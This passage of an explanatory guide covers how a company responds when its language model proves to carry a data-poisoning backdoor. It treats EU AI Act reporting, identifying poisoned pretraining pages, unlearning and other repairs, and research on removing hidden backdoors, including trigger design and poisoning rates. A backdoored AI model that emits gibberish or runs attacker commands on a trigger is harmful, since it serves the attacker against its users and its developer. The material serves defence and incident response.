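- Death or serious harm to a person's health.
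- Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.
- Serious harm to property or the environment.

Poison is therefore not a serious incident until it has led to one of these harms. Once it has, the provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes a link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider only has to link the system to the harm, so it doesn't have to trace the system's behaviour to a training document before reporting. It may also send an incomplete report and finish it later. After reporting, it must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action,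 and tracing could contribute to all of these.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026).

The other duty, in Article 55, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to record serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and to report them "without undue delay" (European Union, 2024). It is more likely to apply to a large chat model. However, the Act defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* identifies a contradiction in how the law treats systems and models. The paper also notes that the legislators chose to define an incident as an outcome that has occurred. On that reading, discovering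 a dormant backdoor would probably not trigger the duty. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 doesn't settle the matter because it doesn't cover Article 55.

The Commission published a template for Article 55 reports on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*). According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. That should make it easier for a provider to report before it knows the cause.

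### Forming and confirming suspects

Suppose the search for the string returns 262 documents. In 250 of them, random tokens follow it. The other 12 are programming tutorials that happen to mention it. Two people can read all 262 in a day, so the company doesn't need influence functions. If the trigger were an ordinary file path, the search might return hundreds of thousands of pages, which would justify the computation needed to rank them with influence functions.

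How much proof the company needs depends on what it plans to do. It can drop the 250 pages from its next corpus immediately, because it would lose nothing of value even if a few of them are harmless. Accusing a data supplier because of a text match would be reckless, since the match doesn't show that the pages caused the gibberish. Before spending millions on retraining, the company should confirm the cause with removal tests on small proxy models. At Olmo 3's price per unit of computing, a proxy with 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, would cost about $300 before post-training. Twenty proxies, some trained with the pages and some without, would cost about $6,000.

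### Repairing the model

Of the four main repairs, only retraining without the suspects depends on finding the documents.

| Repair | What the company must know | Time needed | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the suspects | The poison documents | Weeks or months | The effect of any poison it missed |
| Targeted unlearning | The trigger | Hours, plus testing | Responses to trigger variants, or a different payload |
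| Further fine-tuning on ordinary data | Nothing about the attack | Hours or days | Often the whole backdoor |
| Restricting or screening actions | Which actions would be harmful | Hours | The backdoor itself, and any harm done through text |

Retraining is the most thorough repair if the company has found nearly all the poison, but it produces a new model whose ordinary behaviour the company has to test from the beginning.

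Targeted unlearning trains the existing model to stop responding to the trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) did this by inserting the trigger into ordinary web texts and leaving the rest of each text unchanged, so that the model learned to continue the text as if the trigger weren't there. The trigger appeared in 1% of the samples, or about 200 sequences, after 25 to 50 words. Training for 20 steps, each with 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, was enough to suppress the targeted backdoor. This used about 84 million tokens, or one 70,000th of Olmo 3's pretraining.

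A different technique, gradient ascent, pushes the model away from the payload instead of teaching it a normal response. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) reports that gradient ascent often leaves the trigger active but with a different target. The paper's method trains the model to give the same prediction, and to have similar internal activity, with and without the trigger. An assistant that no longer produced gibberish might therefore still respond abnormally to the string in some other way. After unlearning, the company should compare answers with and without the trigger and look for any difference, not only gibberish.

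Further fine-tuning on ordinary data is the least dependable option. When Bouger and colleagues trained a control model for the same 20 steps on text without triggers, the backdoors still worked. Longer training might weaken them, but Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived SFT, DPO and RL. Souly and colleagues found that training on examples that directly contradict the payload works much better, but the company must know the trigger and payload to write them.

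The company could combine repairs: keep the agent's restrictions in place, unlearn the known trigger in both products within days, and leave the poisoned documents out when it next pretrains a model. It should do the unlearning on a copy and keep the model as it was during the incident, since it may need that version for later attribution.

### Unlearning a backdoor nobody has found

An attacker who planted one trigger may have planted others, and targeted unlearning appears to need each trigger in turn. Bouger and colleagues tested whether removing one backdoor can suppress others. They studied six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, and the eight payloads formed four pairs:

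- Continuing in French or in German.
- Describing something positive or something negative.
- Writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".
- Writing in capitals only or in lower case only.

The team planted all eight backdoors in the Qwen and Llama models by continuing pretraining for 50 steps, with 1% of the samples poisoned for each backdoor. Gaperon's developers had already planted the two language backdoors during its original pretraining, so the team added only the other six. The team then removed one backdoor at a time and tested every trigger on 1,000 new texts. None of the experiments included SFT, preference training or RL after the poisoning.

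In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed letter case also suppressed the French backdoor. Removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. The control run had no effect on any of the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the results.

The two fixed sentences were the exception in every model. Removing other kinds of backdoor barely affected them, and their average success rate stayed near 100% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change of language or style does. This is discouraging for the coding agent case, because a command with a particular server address is also a fixed string. No one has tested the method on gibberish or commands.

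The most relevant result for pretraining poison comes from Gaperon's 8-billion-parameter model, where removing one of the two language backdoors also removed the other, although both dated from the original pretraining. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which the team had added later, weakened both language backdoors. A developer could perhaps remove an attacker's backdoor by planting a harmless one and then removing it. Bouger and colleagues propose this as a defence, either during the original training or after a model is finished.

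To explain why some removals carry over, the team compared how they change the model's internal activity. Take texts that end in one backdoor's trigger. For each component ℓ of the network, let *d*_A(ℓ) be the average change in activity after removing backdoor A, and *d*_B(ℓ) the average change after removing B. The distance between the two removals is then

distance = Σ |*d*_A(ℓ) − *d*_B(ℓ)|, summed over all components

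If the changes in three components are 0.5, 0.2 and 0 for one removal and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 for the other, the distance is 0.3. A backdoor tended to work less often when the removal applied was closer to the one aimed at that backdoor. The rank correlation between distance and remaining success rate averaged 0.88 to 0.95 in the four Qwen and Llama models and was 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. Success rates stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply.

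The company can't use this measure to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone, because calculating it requires texts containing the backdoor's trigger and a model from which someone has already removed the backdoor. A defender who planted and removed a decoy would have no direct way to check whether other backdoors had also disappeared.

The triggers in the study were also very alike, and the team acknowledges that the models may have learned to ignore any run of three odd words in the middle of a text. The procedure might not work against other triggers, such as a file path or a row of punctuation marks. Attackers could also design backdoors that take different changes to remove than common decoys do. The procedure takes little computing and did not substantially lower the models' scores on standard tests, so the company might reasonably add it as a precaution. Lifting the agent's restrictions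 because of it would be unwise.

### Checking other models and closing the incident

The coding agent shares a base model with the assistant, so staff should test it with the trigger string on the first day. Once staff have a list of suspect documents, they can check the company's other corpora for copies. Exact hashes quickly find identical texts but miss pages that another team cleaned differently, so staff should then search for the trigger or a distinctive phrase.

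Finding the pages in another corpus doesn't prove that the model trained on it has the backdoor, so staff must also test that model with the trigger. They should also list every model that learned from the assistant's output. Reading that output may not be enough to show that it's safe, as Clarke and colleagues showed with number lists.

If the company has released its weights, it can't repair the copies that other people downloaded. It has to tell them the trigger so that they can filter or unlearn it, even though publishing it also reveals it to anyone who wants to misuse it. A sensible compromise is to warn known users privately first, then publish the trigger with a repaired version. Other developers may have collected the same pages from the public web, and would need the web addresses and crawl dates as well as the hashes.

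The company can close the incident once the repaired models respond normally to the trigger and its variants, and it has checked the related models and removed the suspect pages from the data it will use next. In the final record, the company should separate the pages it confirmed by a removal test from those it removed only on suspicion. The company could repair the current assistant and close the immediate case without finding the poisoned documents, but the backdoor would probably return if it pretrained a new model on the same corpus.
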